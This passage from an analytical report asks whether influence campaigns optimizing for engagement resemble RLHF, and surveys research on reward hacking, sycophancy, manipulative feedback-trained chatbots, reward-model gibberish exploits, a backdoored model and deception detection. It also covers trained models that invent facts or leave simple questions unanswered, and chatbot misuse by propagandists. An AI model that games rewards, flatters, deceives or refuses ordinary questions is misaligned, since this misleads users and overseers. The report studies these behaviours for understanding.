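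DiResta distinguishes producing content from persuading people, which helps explain how operations can publish a lot and achieve little. For content to have an effect, real people must see it and pay attention, some of them must change their minds, and the change must last long enough to affect what they do. Cheaper writing doesn't directly help an operator with any of these steps. DiResta writes in her newsletter that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact", and she gives a recent example. In 2026 X announced that it had found a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, some 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. Politicians began to talk as if all 200,000 had stirred up opposition to data centers. A Clemson University researcher who reconstructed some of the activity found that the network had essentially no audience. DiResta worries that such exaggeration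 gives people an excuse to dismiss genuine opposition.

### Why the known cases may mislead

All this evidence comes from operations that somebody caught, and failures may be easier to catch than successes. Suppose that 20 of 100 operations build a real audience, and that investigators catch 60 percent of the failures but only 30 percent of the successes. The public record will then contain 48 failures and 6 successes, so the success rate will appear to be 11 percent instead of 20. Nobody knows the true figures, and the bias could be in the opposite direction, since a large audience also attracts investigators. But some detection methods miss the operations one would expect to do best. Two Six Technologies finds accounts through pro-Russia or pro-China hashtags, so it can't detect deep-cover accounts that pose as locals and never mention either country.

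Model developers' evidence is limited in a different way, because they often see an operation before it has had time to attract anyone. Anthropic says it may detect operators while they are still planning and writing, and in several cases it banned them before they could build an audience. Low engagement on the day of a ban doesn't show what the operation would have achieved a year later. Developers also have an interest in reporting that misuse of their products accomplished little, although that doesn't make the finding wrong.

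The best evidence against the skeptics comes from a platform's own records. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 49 networks that Meta had identified, 36 of them financially motivated. Meta and outside researchers collaborated on the study, which measured who saw the content using data that only a platform has. Over eight months the networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, about 15 percent of the platform's active American adults. Their 81,729 posts received 175 million views on Facebook, an average of more than 2,100 per post. In theory, that is enough to distinguish a 2 percent engagement rate from a 4 percent rate with one post of each kind, or 2.0 percent from 2.2 percent with about 38 posts of each kind.

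Reach was very uneven, with three of the 49 networks accounting for over 70 percent of the users reached. Two of those three seemed to be using politics to attract an audience for profit. Among people who saw any of this content in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3 percent of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Skeptics can reasonably reply that the typical network had little to learn from, but they can't claim that no operation has ever had enough data. The three large networks also owed their reach to ordinary users who reshared their posts. People choose what to pass on, so the content probably mattered more in these cases than it did in Fish Food. Appel and colleagues don't establish whether the operators studied their numbers.

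A network can also pool results across its accounts. The account that needed 17 months to confirm a 20% improvement would need about half a day if its operator ran a thousand similar accounts, or about five days if only a tenth of the posts were original, the share Two Six Technologies found in 2026. However, the pooled count would still include the network's own likes and shares. Anthropic found one commercial platform whose dashboards tracked views generated by its own fake accounts.

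Averages across a network can also hide the stronger signal that a few accounts receive. Each year Two Six Technologies found about 15 pro-Russia accounts with tens of thousands of followers, which averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post. Some of those engagements came from other fake accounts, but many were real. In 2026, 72 percent of these accounts' posts contained original content, and they supplied much of the material that the rest of the network repeated. The people who write for such a network may therefore get usable feedback even though most of its accounts get almost none. This seriously weakens the skeptics' argument, which assumes that learning depends on the response to the typical account.

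Operators who lack an audience can try to buy one, but much of the engagement for sale is fake, and they can learn nothing about real readers from it. For NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), researchers bought fake engagement on seven platforms to test their defenses. According to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*, about 252 euros bought more than 100,000 likes, views and other reactions. Advertising does reach real people, but Appel and colleagues found that only 12 of the 49 networks of 2020 ran any ads.

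Fraudsters have more reason than political propagandists to pay for reach, because a successful message brings in money. OpenAI judged that targeted ads were a key source of engagement for a romance scam it disrupted, which was probably run from Cambodia. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated engagement bait to find targets for gift-card fraud. An operation that large probably gets plenty of reactions, and its operators can also count the payments they receive, which are their real goal. The skeptics' case is therefore much weaker for fraud than for political propaganda.

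Some researchers also doubt that persuasion is the right test for propaganda. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, write that Russia's operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what people talk about. Jackson interviewed Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whose team tracked fabricated stories about Ukraine's president as they spread through social media and into Google searches. If an operator mainly wants attention, views and shares measure success much better than they measure belief. A campaign could then succeed while persuading almost nobody, although it would need a large enough audience to learn which stories people repeat.

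## The view that both loops exploit human judgment in the same way, and the case against it

The skeptics' argument leaves open what would happen to an influence operation that did get enough reactions to learn from. If both loops fail for the same reason, experiments on training AI models could help answer that.

People who hold this view point out that the operator and the laboratory both keep the outputs that people react to well. That reaction depends partly on what the operator or laboratory wants, such as a changed mind or a correct answer, and partly on other things, such as length, flattery, anger or luck. Selecting for the reaction selects for all of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the clicks of simulated users. They attribute the resulting manipulation to imperfect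 feedback rather than their choice of algorithm, and they expect any form of feedback to be open to gaming to some degree. They add that companies already train recommender systems in much the same way.

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the mechanism mathematically. Whether training makes a model agree with users more often depends on the covariance between agreeing and reward in the starting model's answers, meaning the extent to which the two go together. To a first approximation,

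change in how often the model agrees = covariance(agreeing, reward) / β,

where β is again the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose half of the starting model's answers agree with the user, those answers score 0.4 points higher than the rest, and β is 1. The covariance is 0.1, so training raises the share of agreeing answers from 50 to about 60 percent.

Suppose half of an operator's posts are angry, and the angry ones draw one and a half times as much engagement as the others. If the operator divides each new batch in proportion to the engagement each type received, 60 percent of the posts will be angry after one round and 88 percent after five. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and nobody has to know that agreement raises ratings or that anger raises engagement.

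### How much of a winning score is real

Modeling a score as real value plus independent error, both following bell curves, also shows what this kind of selection can achieve. For example, someone might try 100 versions of a text, whose real values have a standard deviation of 1, and keep the one with the highest score.

If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is about 3.5 above the average, but its real value is only about 1.8 above. If the error's standard deviation is 3, the gains are about 7.9 and 0.8. A noisier score makes the apparent success bigger and the real success smaller. The general formulas are

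measured gain = m × √(1 + s²) and real gain = m / √(1 + s²),

where s is the standard deviation of the error and m is how far the best of n draws from a standard bell curve lies above the average (about 2.5 when n is 100).

| Versions tried | Measured gain, error 1 | Real gain, error 1 | Measured gain, error 3 | Real gain, error 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
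| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 1.2 |

In this model, a noisy score limits the real gain more than trying few versions does. Trying more versions increases the gain, but slowly. With the noisier score, it would take more than 50 million versions to match the real gain that the better score gives with 100.

Training against a reward model seems to follow similar rules. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve and prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed

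σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the KL term and the data term sets the ceiling. They then tested the data term by using a large reward model in place of the human judge and training smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest of these models, the square root of log M accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the best gain achieved. The square root of log M grows by only about 40 percent as M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000.

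The result also limits how many versions are worth trying. Picking the best of n outputs produces a KL divergence of about log n − 1, so the useful number of versions rises roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Beyond that number, extra versions mostly increase the chance of picking one by mistake. Aouad and colleagues used no human raters, and nobody has tested the formula on a campaign. If it carries over, software that can write thousands of versions is of little use to an operator without an audience. Skeptics argue the same on other grounds.

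### Why viral hits teach so little

Under a bell curve, very large errors almost never happen. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are far more common than that. Reactions on social media are much less even than a bell curve. For example, most tweets from the networks that Twitter removed in 2022 got no likes, while one drew more than 31,000 engagements.

Suppose a post's score equals its real value, except that one post in a hundred gets a lucky boost, perhaps because a celebrity shares it. The boosts vary greatly in size, but all are much larger than any difference in quality. An operator who picks the highest-scoring of 10 posts gains about 1.4 in real value on average, because only about one batch in ten contains a boosted post. Picking from 100 gains about 0.9, because nearly two thirds of batches contain one. Picking from 1,000 gains practically nothing, because a boosted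 post almost always wins, and boosted posts are no better on average than the others.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes the same model for several kinds of error. If the goal and the errors both follow bell curves, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers shrinks toward zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. If the goal has a limited range and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the real value of the selected items first rises, then drops sharply, and ends at the average of items nobody selected.

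They also estimate how selective one can be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the overall correlation between score and goal is 0.9, selecting anything narrower than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 percent. These are rough estimates for one family of distributions. Still, a correlation of 0.9 would be very high for engagement and persuasion, so even a metric with a high reported correlation can be a bad basis for selecting the top-scoring content.

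Selection can still work when views are heavy-tailed, depending on whether the error or the goal has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the goal's tail is heavier, the top scores become excellent indicators of the goal. This may be true for a fraudster who counts payments, if a few messages bring in most of the money.

Error also matters less to an operator who only wants attention, because views gained by luck still count. But the operator can't rely on the same luck again. In Fish Food, the size of the posting account probably explained most of the spread in views, so copying the wording of the most-viewed tweet would not have drawn the same audience.

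### When selection does harm

With independent error, selection can do no worse than choosing a version at random, because a better version needs less luck to win and so is always at least as likely to win as a worse one. Selection lowers real value below its starting point only when something harmful raises the score, so that error and harm occur together.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example at the opposite extreme, a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. Such a score still ranks the outputs correctly, so choosing the top one does no harm. Citing earlier theory, the paper lists several ways real quality can change as optimization pressure grows, including steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, and an immediate decline.

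The rise and fall can happen even with a score that looks reliable beforehand. The table below adapts an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A model responds to a question with a good answer (quality 0.9) 49 percent of the time, a mediocre answer (0.6) 49 percent of the time, and a poor but eye-catching answer (0.4) 2 percent of the time. Quality makes up 60 percent of the reward and being eye-catching makes up the other 40 percent, so the rewards are 0.54 for the good answer, 0.36 for the mediocre one and 0.64 for the eye-catching one.

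| Penalty β during training | Share of eye-catching answers | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Gentle training improves quality because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once the mediocre answers are gone, stronger training starts replacing good answers with eye-catching ones. Anyone who had checked the reward on the starting model's answers would have found that higher scores usually meant better answers, because eye-catching answers that outscored better ones were so rare.

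On social media, the audience also changes in response to what it sees. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation program whose user gradually comes to like whatever the program has shown. They scored 100,000 settings of the program with a measure that underestimated this effect. Across all settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. But the setting that scored highest on the measure produced an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best setting produced 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this as an illustration, not as proof that real platforms behave this way.

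### What later work has changed since the 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues found the rise and fall in trained models and put it into formulas. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true score follows

d × (a − b × d) when picking the best of many answers, and

d × (a − b × log d) in reinforcement learning.

The constant a describes how quickly the true score improves at first, and b describes how quickly errors reduce that improvement. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. This formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

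Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model had learned from. For instance, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher because longer answers are better among ordinary ones, and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. The researchers also warned that the formulas might fail for models that could deliberately manipulate their scores, which theirs could not. This warning matters more now that models are far more capable.

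*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too. Training a new reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but Wang and colleagues note in their survey of reward hacking that each repetition helps less than the last.

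Quality does not always decline eventually, however. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models of one to two billion parameters against small reward models, with an ordinary KL penalty, and measured true quality with two larger reward models. Between 41 and 66 percent of the rise in score had no matching rise in quality, yet quality leveled off instead of falling. They credit the penalty, since quality clearly dropped only in a run with a much weaker one. An operator or developer who keeps optimizing after quality levels off in this way wastes effort but does little further damage.

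Even a large reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the truth. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to exploit one of the two large reward models that Wang, Du and colleagues had used. The language model learned to produce meaningless strings that scored 43.8 on average, while answers written by GPT-5 scored 17.5. This probably doesn't undermine the finding that quality leveled off. The models in that experiment were not trained against the larger reward models, so nothing pushed them toward such strings, and separate AI judges agreed with the larger reward models' preferences about 86 percent of the time.

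How reliable the KL penalty is depends again on the tails. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. If the extreme rewards come from error, the model's answers may be no better than before. The penalty fails because it depends on how much more often the model gives an answer, not on how high that answer scores.

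Suppose the starting model gives a certain worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer at 10,000. If training makes the answer appear one time in a hundred, users would still see normal behavior 99 percent of the time, but the average reward rises by about 100 points. The KL divergence from the starting model rises by only about 0.08, compared with about 3.6 for picking the best of 100 answers.

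If the error instead has light tails and is independent of quality, loosening the penalty can raise quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two publicly available reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

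If reward models have light-tailed errors, the declines that Gao and colleagues observed need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were probably not independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make answers worse. They concede that a better search might find heavier tails. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish shows that much higher undeserved scores exist, at least in a newer reward model. But they switched off the KL penalty, which would presumably have kept training away from such strings because ordinary models are so unlikely to write them.

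Optimizing for engagement has neither of these protections. A few posts get enormous counts without anyone searching for them, and no statistical penalty stops an operator from copying them.

### Which of these failures involve human judgment

In RLHF, an output can earn a high score without fooling anybody, because the reward model can mispredict the rater's judgment. The rater can also be wrong about whether the output is correct. Wen and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of reward: actual correctness, the rating a person gives under time pressure, and the automatic score used in training. In their programming task, people's verdicts correlated more strongly with a crude automatic score (0.59) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). The crude score checked only whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which is close to what the evaluators were checking.

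Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of the human, so they studied only the difference between reward models. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who choose answers that only appear to be what they want. Aouad and colleagues also used large reward models as the standard, as did Wang, Du and colleagues. The best-known curves in this field therefore involve no human misjudgment and can't show that propagandists and laboratories exploit the same weaknesses in people.

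The gibberish is the clearest case of a failure in the software alone, because anyone can see that the strings are meaningless. Random strings scored about −3.4, so finding the ones that scored well took optimization. People can reject such output once they notice it, so Wen and colleagues consider this kind of exploit less harmful than one that also misleads the rater.

Reward models trained on the same pool of data can also have different weaknesses. Wang, Du and colleagues compared two that were trained on comparisons from the same pool and were equally accurate. Neither could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained on its scores invented details about nonexistent books, towns and laws in at least 97 percent of tests. The other gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and models trained on its scores left between 67 and 98 percent of simple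 factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up.

The result for flattery was different. Both reward models scored an answer about the same whether or not it went along with a user's mistake, and the tendency to go along did not grow. This fits the covariance formula, since training increases a fault only if the fault raises the score. It also counts against the idea that all optimizers exploit the same weaknesses, since optimizers with different judges can exploit different ones.

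A rater's opinion can differ from the truth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests that raters who are tired or can't easily evaluate an answer may assume that longer is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that mental shortcuts trade accuracy for speed and become more common under time pressure, and that standard RLHF treats hasty and careful judgments alike.

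A campaign's engagement metrics can misrepresent how real people responded, and that response may not reflect any change in what they believe or do. Fake accounts, accidental clicks and the platform's ranking software all cause the first problem. Like a reward model's prediction errors, these counting errors have little to do with human judgment.

When a rater's verdict differs from the truth, the rater is harmed, but when readers respond to a post without changing their beliefs, the campaign's operator is frustrated. The two gaps may look similar, but only the first necessarily involves a mistake in judgment. A rater who approves a wrong answer has made a mistake, while a reader who shares an angry post and keeps the same opinions has not been persuaded and has not necessarily made one. An operator who pushes engagement too far may therefore end up running a popular account that changes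 nobody's mind.

The campaign could still be harmful. The operator doesn't measure whether a post is true, and the operator's goal may not require it to be. A false story can mislead readers about a hospital even if it does nothing for the politician the operator works for.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The two loops also differ in most of their practical details, as the table shows. Its middle column describes ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

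| | Training on human ratings | Optimizing posts on engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Who reacts | Contractors who know they are judging a model's answers | Strangers who usually don't know who is behind the post or that anyone is learning from them, and sometimes fake accounts |
| What they are answering | "Which of these answers is better?" | No question at all. They click or share for their own reasons |
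| Amount of data | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons, which a reward model turns into an unlimited supply of scores | Anything from almost nothing to millions of views, often concentrated on a few posts |
| Delay | Weeks for new human comparisons, almost none for reward-model scores | Seconds to a day or two |
| What changes | The model's weights, and so its answers to every prompt | The next posts, topics or accounts, and a model's weights only if the operator retrains one |
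| What limits drift | A penalty on leaving the starting model, and tests before release | The message the operator has to promote, the false identity and the budget |
| Who fights back | Nobody, as a rule, though raters can be careless | Platforms, investigators, journalists and rival campaigns |

Much of the case against the analogy is that raters are asked to make a judgment, while people scrolling through posts are not. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt and tries to say which is better, so training that exploits the ratings is exploiting a judgment. Someone scrolling may share a post out of amusement, loyalty or boredom. The operator therefore learns mainly how to capture attention, and a weakness in what people pay attention to doesn't necessarily affect how they make careful comparisons. Raters also provide cleaner evidence, because they see both answers under the same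 conditions.

Changing a model's weights spreads a learned habit much further than changing a text does. A habit learned from ratings of medical answers can appear in answers about tax, while a successful post about a hospital affects only the posts that someone models on it. But reward hacking can also happen when only text changes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes an optimizer that changed only the wording of a prompt. One rewrite raised the measured match between a model's explanations and the expected ones from 23 to 80 percent by copying the expected explanations' vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at identifying defects.

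The two loops also limit drift differently. A KL penalty discourages anything the starting model would rarely write, good or bad. An operator hired to praise a politician can't drift into cat videos, however popular, because the client would stop paying. That keeps the campaign on its subject but doesn't prevent falsehood, since a lie about the politician's rival would also suit the client.

The most important practical difference may be that platforms actively oppose campaigns, whereas raters don't usually resist the optimizer. Platforms remove accounts and change how they rank posts, so the relationship between content and engagement keeps shifting and what an operator has learned goes out of date. The curves and formulas from RLHF describe what happens as optimization increases against a judge that stays the same, a condition that seldom lasts long for a campaign.

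Intent is a deeper difference than any in the table, because the adversary is trying to deceive people, while the laboratory regards deception as a failure. A laboratory that finds its model misleading raters has a reason to change the ratings, the reward or the model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. An adversary who finds that a false story works has a reason to write more like it. Over many rounds, laboratories should therefore remove some of the tricks that models learn in training, while adversaries keep the ones that work. Commercial pressure can weaken a laboratory's motive to remove them, since flattered customers may come back, but it doesn't make deception the goal.

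Intent may also affect what investigators can detect. Wen and colleagues tested a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect deception. The method had almost perfectly identified a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a signal. It did no better than chance on models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF. Planted and accidental deception can evidently look different inside a model, even if they fool readers in the same way.

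Defenders of the analogy can reply that the covariance formula includes only a reward and a behavior, so its result doesn't depend on the intent of whoever runs the loop. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that models tuned to win over audiences became more deceptive even when instructed to be truthful. Many real cases also fall between the propagandist and the well-meaning laboratory. Most of the deceptive networks that Meta identified around the 2020 election were run for money and used deception as a means of making it.

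Some developers are also removing the practical differences between the two loops. *RLNVR* (2025) proposes using real-world engagement as a training signal in place of carefully collected comparisons. A model trained that way would learn, as an operator does, from strangers who hadn't been asked a specific question, even though its developer did not intend to deceive anyone.

The reply refutes the claim that good intentions keep a training loop safe, but it doesn't show that the two loops exploit the same weaknesses. That depends on who reacts and what they are trying to do. Experiments in which hurried raters approve wrong answers are useful evidence about readers trying to work out whether a post is true, but poor evidence about those who share it because it is funny.

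## Do real operations change what they publish because of their metrics?

Comparing a campaign with a model in training assumes that the campaign learns from its audience. Its posts alone can't settle whether it does, but internal records sometimes can, and since 2018 a good many have become public through indictments, leaks and the text that operators typed into commercial chatbots. They allow a rough grading on a ladder with five rungs:

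- The operation measures nothing.
- It measures output, such as how many posts its staff write.
- It measures engagement.
- It changes its content because of engagement.
- It runs controlled tests, such as A/B tests.

An operation closes the feedback loop when it changes its content because of engagement, but this is hard to document. To prove it, an investigator would want an instruction that cites the engagement numbers, followed by different posts, because operators also change what they publish when the news changes, a client complains or a platform removes their accounts. A grade on this ladder is therefore a minimum, since some operations may have reached a higher one without leaving a record.

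### The Internet Research Agency

In February 2018, a US grand jury indicted the Internet Research Agency, the St. Petersburg company behind the 2016 Twitter campaign. Prosecutors alleged in *United States v. Internet Research Agency* that it tracked the size of its posts' American audience, changes in that size, and the likes, comments and reposts the posts drew. They alleged that managers received reports on particular pages and individual posts. They also alleged that the agency reviewed the work of its "specialists", the employees who ran the accounts, and told them how to improve it, including how to balance text, images and video.

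The indictment doesn't say that managers based their instructions on the metrics. It says the reviews were meant to make the accounts look as if Americans ran them, and the criticism it quotes isn't about engagement. In September 2016, a reviewer faulted the specialist who ran a Facebook group called Secured Borders for publishing too few posts against Hillary Clinton, and called it "imperative to intensify" the criticism.

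The posts themselves give a stronger hint of learning. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* (DiResta et al., 2018), a report for the Senate Intelligence Committee, traced an Instagram account that began with jokes about Kermit the Frog, moved on to *The Simpsons*, and finally settled on Christian images under the name Army of Jesus. There was no obvious political reason to drop Kermit, so the operators were most likely looking for something people would follow. This is an inference from outside the operation, but it fits the tracking that prosecutors described.

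The agency therefore certainly measured engagement and probably changed some content because of it. The indictment describes no controlled tests. It also doesn't explain what the agency did when its political line called for content that got less engagement, though the Secured Borders review suggests that the political line could take priority.

### The Social Design Agency and its paymasters

The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, ran "Doppelganger", a campaign best known for publishing false articles on imitations of Western newspapers' websites. The US Justice Department seized 32 domains connected with the campaign in September 2024. The FBI affidavit supporting the seizure includes planning documents from the company, which the FBI says worked under the direction of Russia's presidential administration. One aim in these documents was to raise to 51 percent the share of Americans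 who thought their country was doing too much for Ukraine.

The company could have learned almost nothing from a target for public opinion, even though such a target is closer to the real goal than a count of likes. If the campaign moved American opinion by a tenth of a percentage point, or about 260,000 adults, detecting the shift by the usual statistical standards would take two polls of nearly four million people each. But if events in the war moved opinion by five points, any poll would show it and the company could take the credit.

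The company counted its output day to day. Internal files leaked to journalists in 2024 record 33.9 million comments in the first four months of that year, or about 280,000 a day.

Thomas Rid, who studies the history of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, read the leaked files and argues in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the company inflated its results for the officials who paid it. Its staff gathered Western news articles and official warnings about Doppelganger and presented them as proof of success. In his view, the company benefited more from alarm among the people exposing the campaign than from any effect on ordinary readers.

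Rid's reading explains why a company that achieved so little would keep careful records of its work. But the files mostly show what the company told the officials paying it. Its managers may have privately kept more accurate figures, since a contractor can exaggerate to a client and still want to know which articles people read. The officials may also have known the reports were exaggerated and kept paying because they wanted visible activity. On the ladder, the company clearly measured output. The press coverage it collected was a kind of reaction, but it came from journalists and governments who had detected the campaign, and it didn't help the writers predict what German or American readers would believe.

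### Schedules, profiles and status reports

Outsiders once needed a court case or a leak to see records like these. AI companies now see parts of some operations directly, because the operators use chatbots to write content, build software and edit documents.

Some reported operations automate most of their work without measuring or learning from their audience's response. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a single operator in Bangladesh who produced false news in support of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The operator's software asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions. A second program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube at least a month ahead, too early to take account of how the previous week's videos did. The operator may have looked at the statistics occasionally, but the system had no way to use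 them. In Kenya, another operator had Claude turn talking points into batches of exactly 50 tweets and used the same procedure to advertise retail brands.

The first influence-for-hire network that Anthropic exposed looks more responsive, but it was reacting to other people's posts rather than to how its own posts had done. According to the company's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025), the network ran more than 100 invented personas for several clients. Claude wrote for the personas and decided whether each one should like, share, comment on or ignore someone else's post, based on the clients' political aims and the personas' supposed characters. The network kept records of what each persona had said and done, so it at least measured output.

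The documents leaked from GoLaxy, the Chinese company whose content supposedly adapts in real time, are harder to assess. According to the Vanderbilt researchers who obtained them, the company had compiled profiles of more than 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 members of Congress. Profiles can help an operator choose whom to approach and how, but they describe people before a campaign begins, so they are not feedback on it. The researchers' accounts include no results from a live campaign showing GoLaxy's content adapting to engagement.

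An operation run by Chinese law enforcement left much clearer evidence that it measured its results. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user who had ChatGPT edit regular status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against foreign politicians and critics of the Chinese government. According to one of these status reports, 300 people in a single province worked on such operations. In another, the user recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms and that fewer than 150 of them had received over 300 shares or comments. That rate, less than three posts in a thousand, reflects poorly on the unit, so internal reports are not always exaggerated.

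In late October 2025 this operation's accounts began attacking Sanae Takaichi, who had just become Japan's prime minister, with a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". In November a version in more natural Japanese appeared, more likely because somebody who knew Japanese well had noticed that the first was clumsy than because of engagement metrics. One YouTube channel posted the same video of Takaichi three times in about three weeks, first under an English title, then with the original hashtag and then with the new one. These posts could be the beginnings of an A/B test, but by November 28 none had more than four views, so there were no results to compare.

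The operation also seems to have followed its plan closely. In mid-October the user asked ChatGPT to help design a six-element campaign against Takaichi, and the model refused. Two weeks later the user submitted a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered all the elements except the one about conditions in Inner Mongolia. By the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts within days, which would have made it hard to learn from them even if they had found an audience.

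The same officials got better information from harassment. Their reports mentioned dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up entirely. Results like these are close to the real goal of silencing critics, which supports Schroeder and colleagues' concern about harassment. The claims may still be selective. OpenAI checked three of the accounts that the user described attacking, and all three were still active at the end of November 2025, although X had restricted one.

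### When staff optimize the report

In most of these operations, the people who write the posts have to satisfy someone, such as a manager, a ministry or a client, who rarely sees the audience and relies on reports. The reports then become a second proxy on top of engagement, and the staff who write them have a strong incentive to make them look good.

A platform aimed at Malaysian politics had this problem in its software. Anthropic traced the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to it as a service. The platform controlled about a thousand fake X accounts, and its dashboards displayed the likes and views that these accounts generated for each target. The total for one senior official's account was in the millions. Users could also set how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime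 minister's account. Anthropic could not check the totals and found no evidence that the campaign had spread into authentic communities.

An operator who can choose the number of views learns nothing about the public from that number. A client who pays for views gets them even if nobody reads the content. This is reward hacking if the client wanted to be popular, but it may not be if the client wanted to look popular, since a high view count could impress voters or journalists who don't know where it came from. The records don't show anyone subtracting the artificial views to see what real people had done.

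An operator in the Central African Republic used scores to manage writers. The operator, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, supplied material to Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, had set up the station in 2017. According to Anthropic, the operator had Claude draft criteria for scoring employees' articles and a procedure for dismissing people after three warnings, then asked it which employees to keep. The employment contracts required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. When Claude pointed out that the scoring gave weight to politics, the operator kept that part under a neutral name.

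This is a complete feedback loop, and in one respect it resembles RLHF more than a count of likes does, because a judge scores written work against a standard and the people who produce high-scoring work stay. But the employer does the judging without any input from listeners, so writers will learn what the employer likes, whether or not it persuades listeners in Bangui. An operation aligned with the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, also relied on approval from above. A committee approved its content, and staff who corrected drafts reported to managers.

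In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations that used ChatGPT for internal reports. The Russian one, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", targeted several Latin American countries and tried above all to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write to an unidentified superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create campaign content. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) adds that the reports also covered pay, hiring and dismissals.

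Some of the successes the operators reported were real. They wrote that they had posed as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. By their account, some schools sent back photographs (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish article about it led a Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, which it had not done for any operation it had disrupted before.

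But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Lautman gives two examples of claims that overlapped with the work of Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of Wagner: a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against Milei in Buenos Aires. OpenAI couldn't establish whether the same organization was behind both operations. If it was, the operators may have deserved at least some of the credit.

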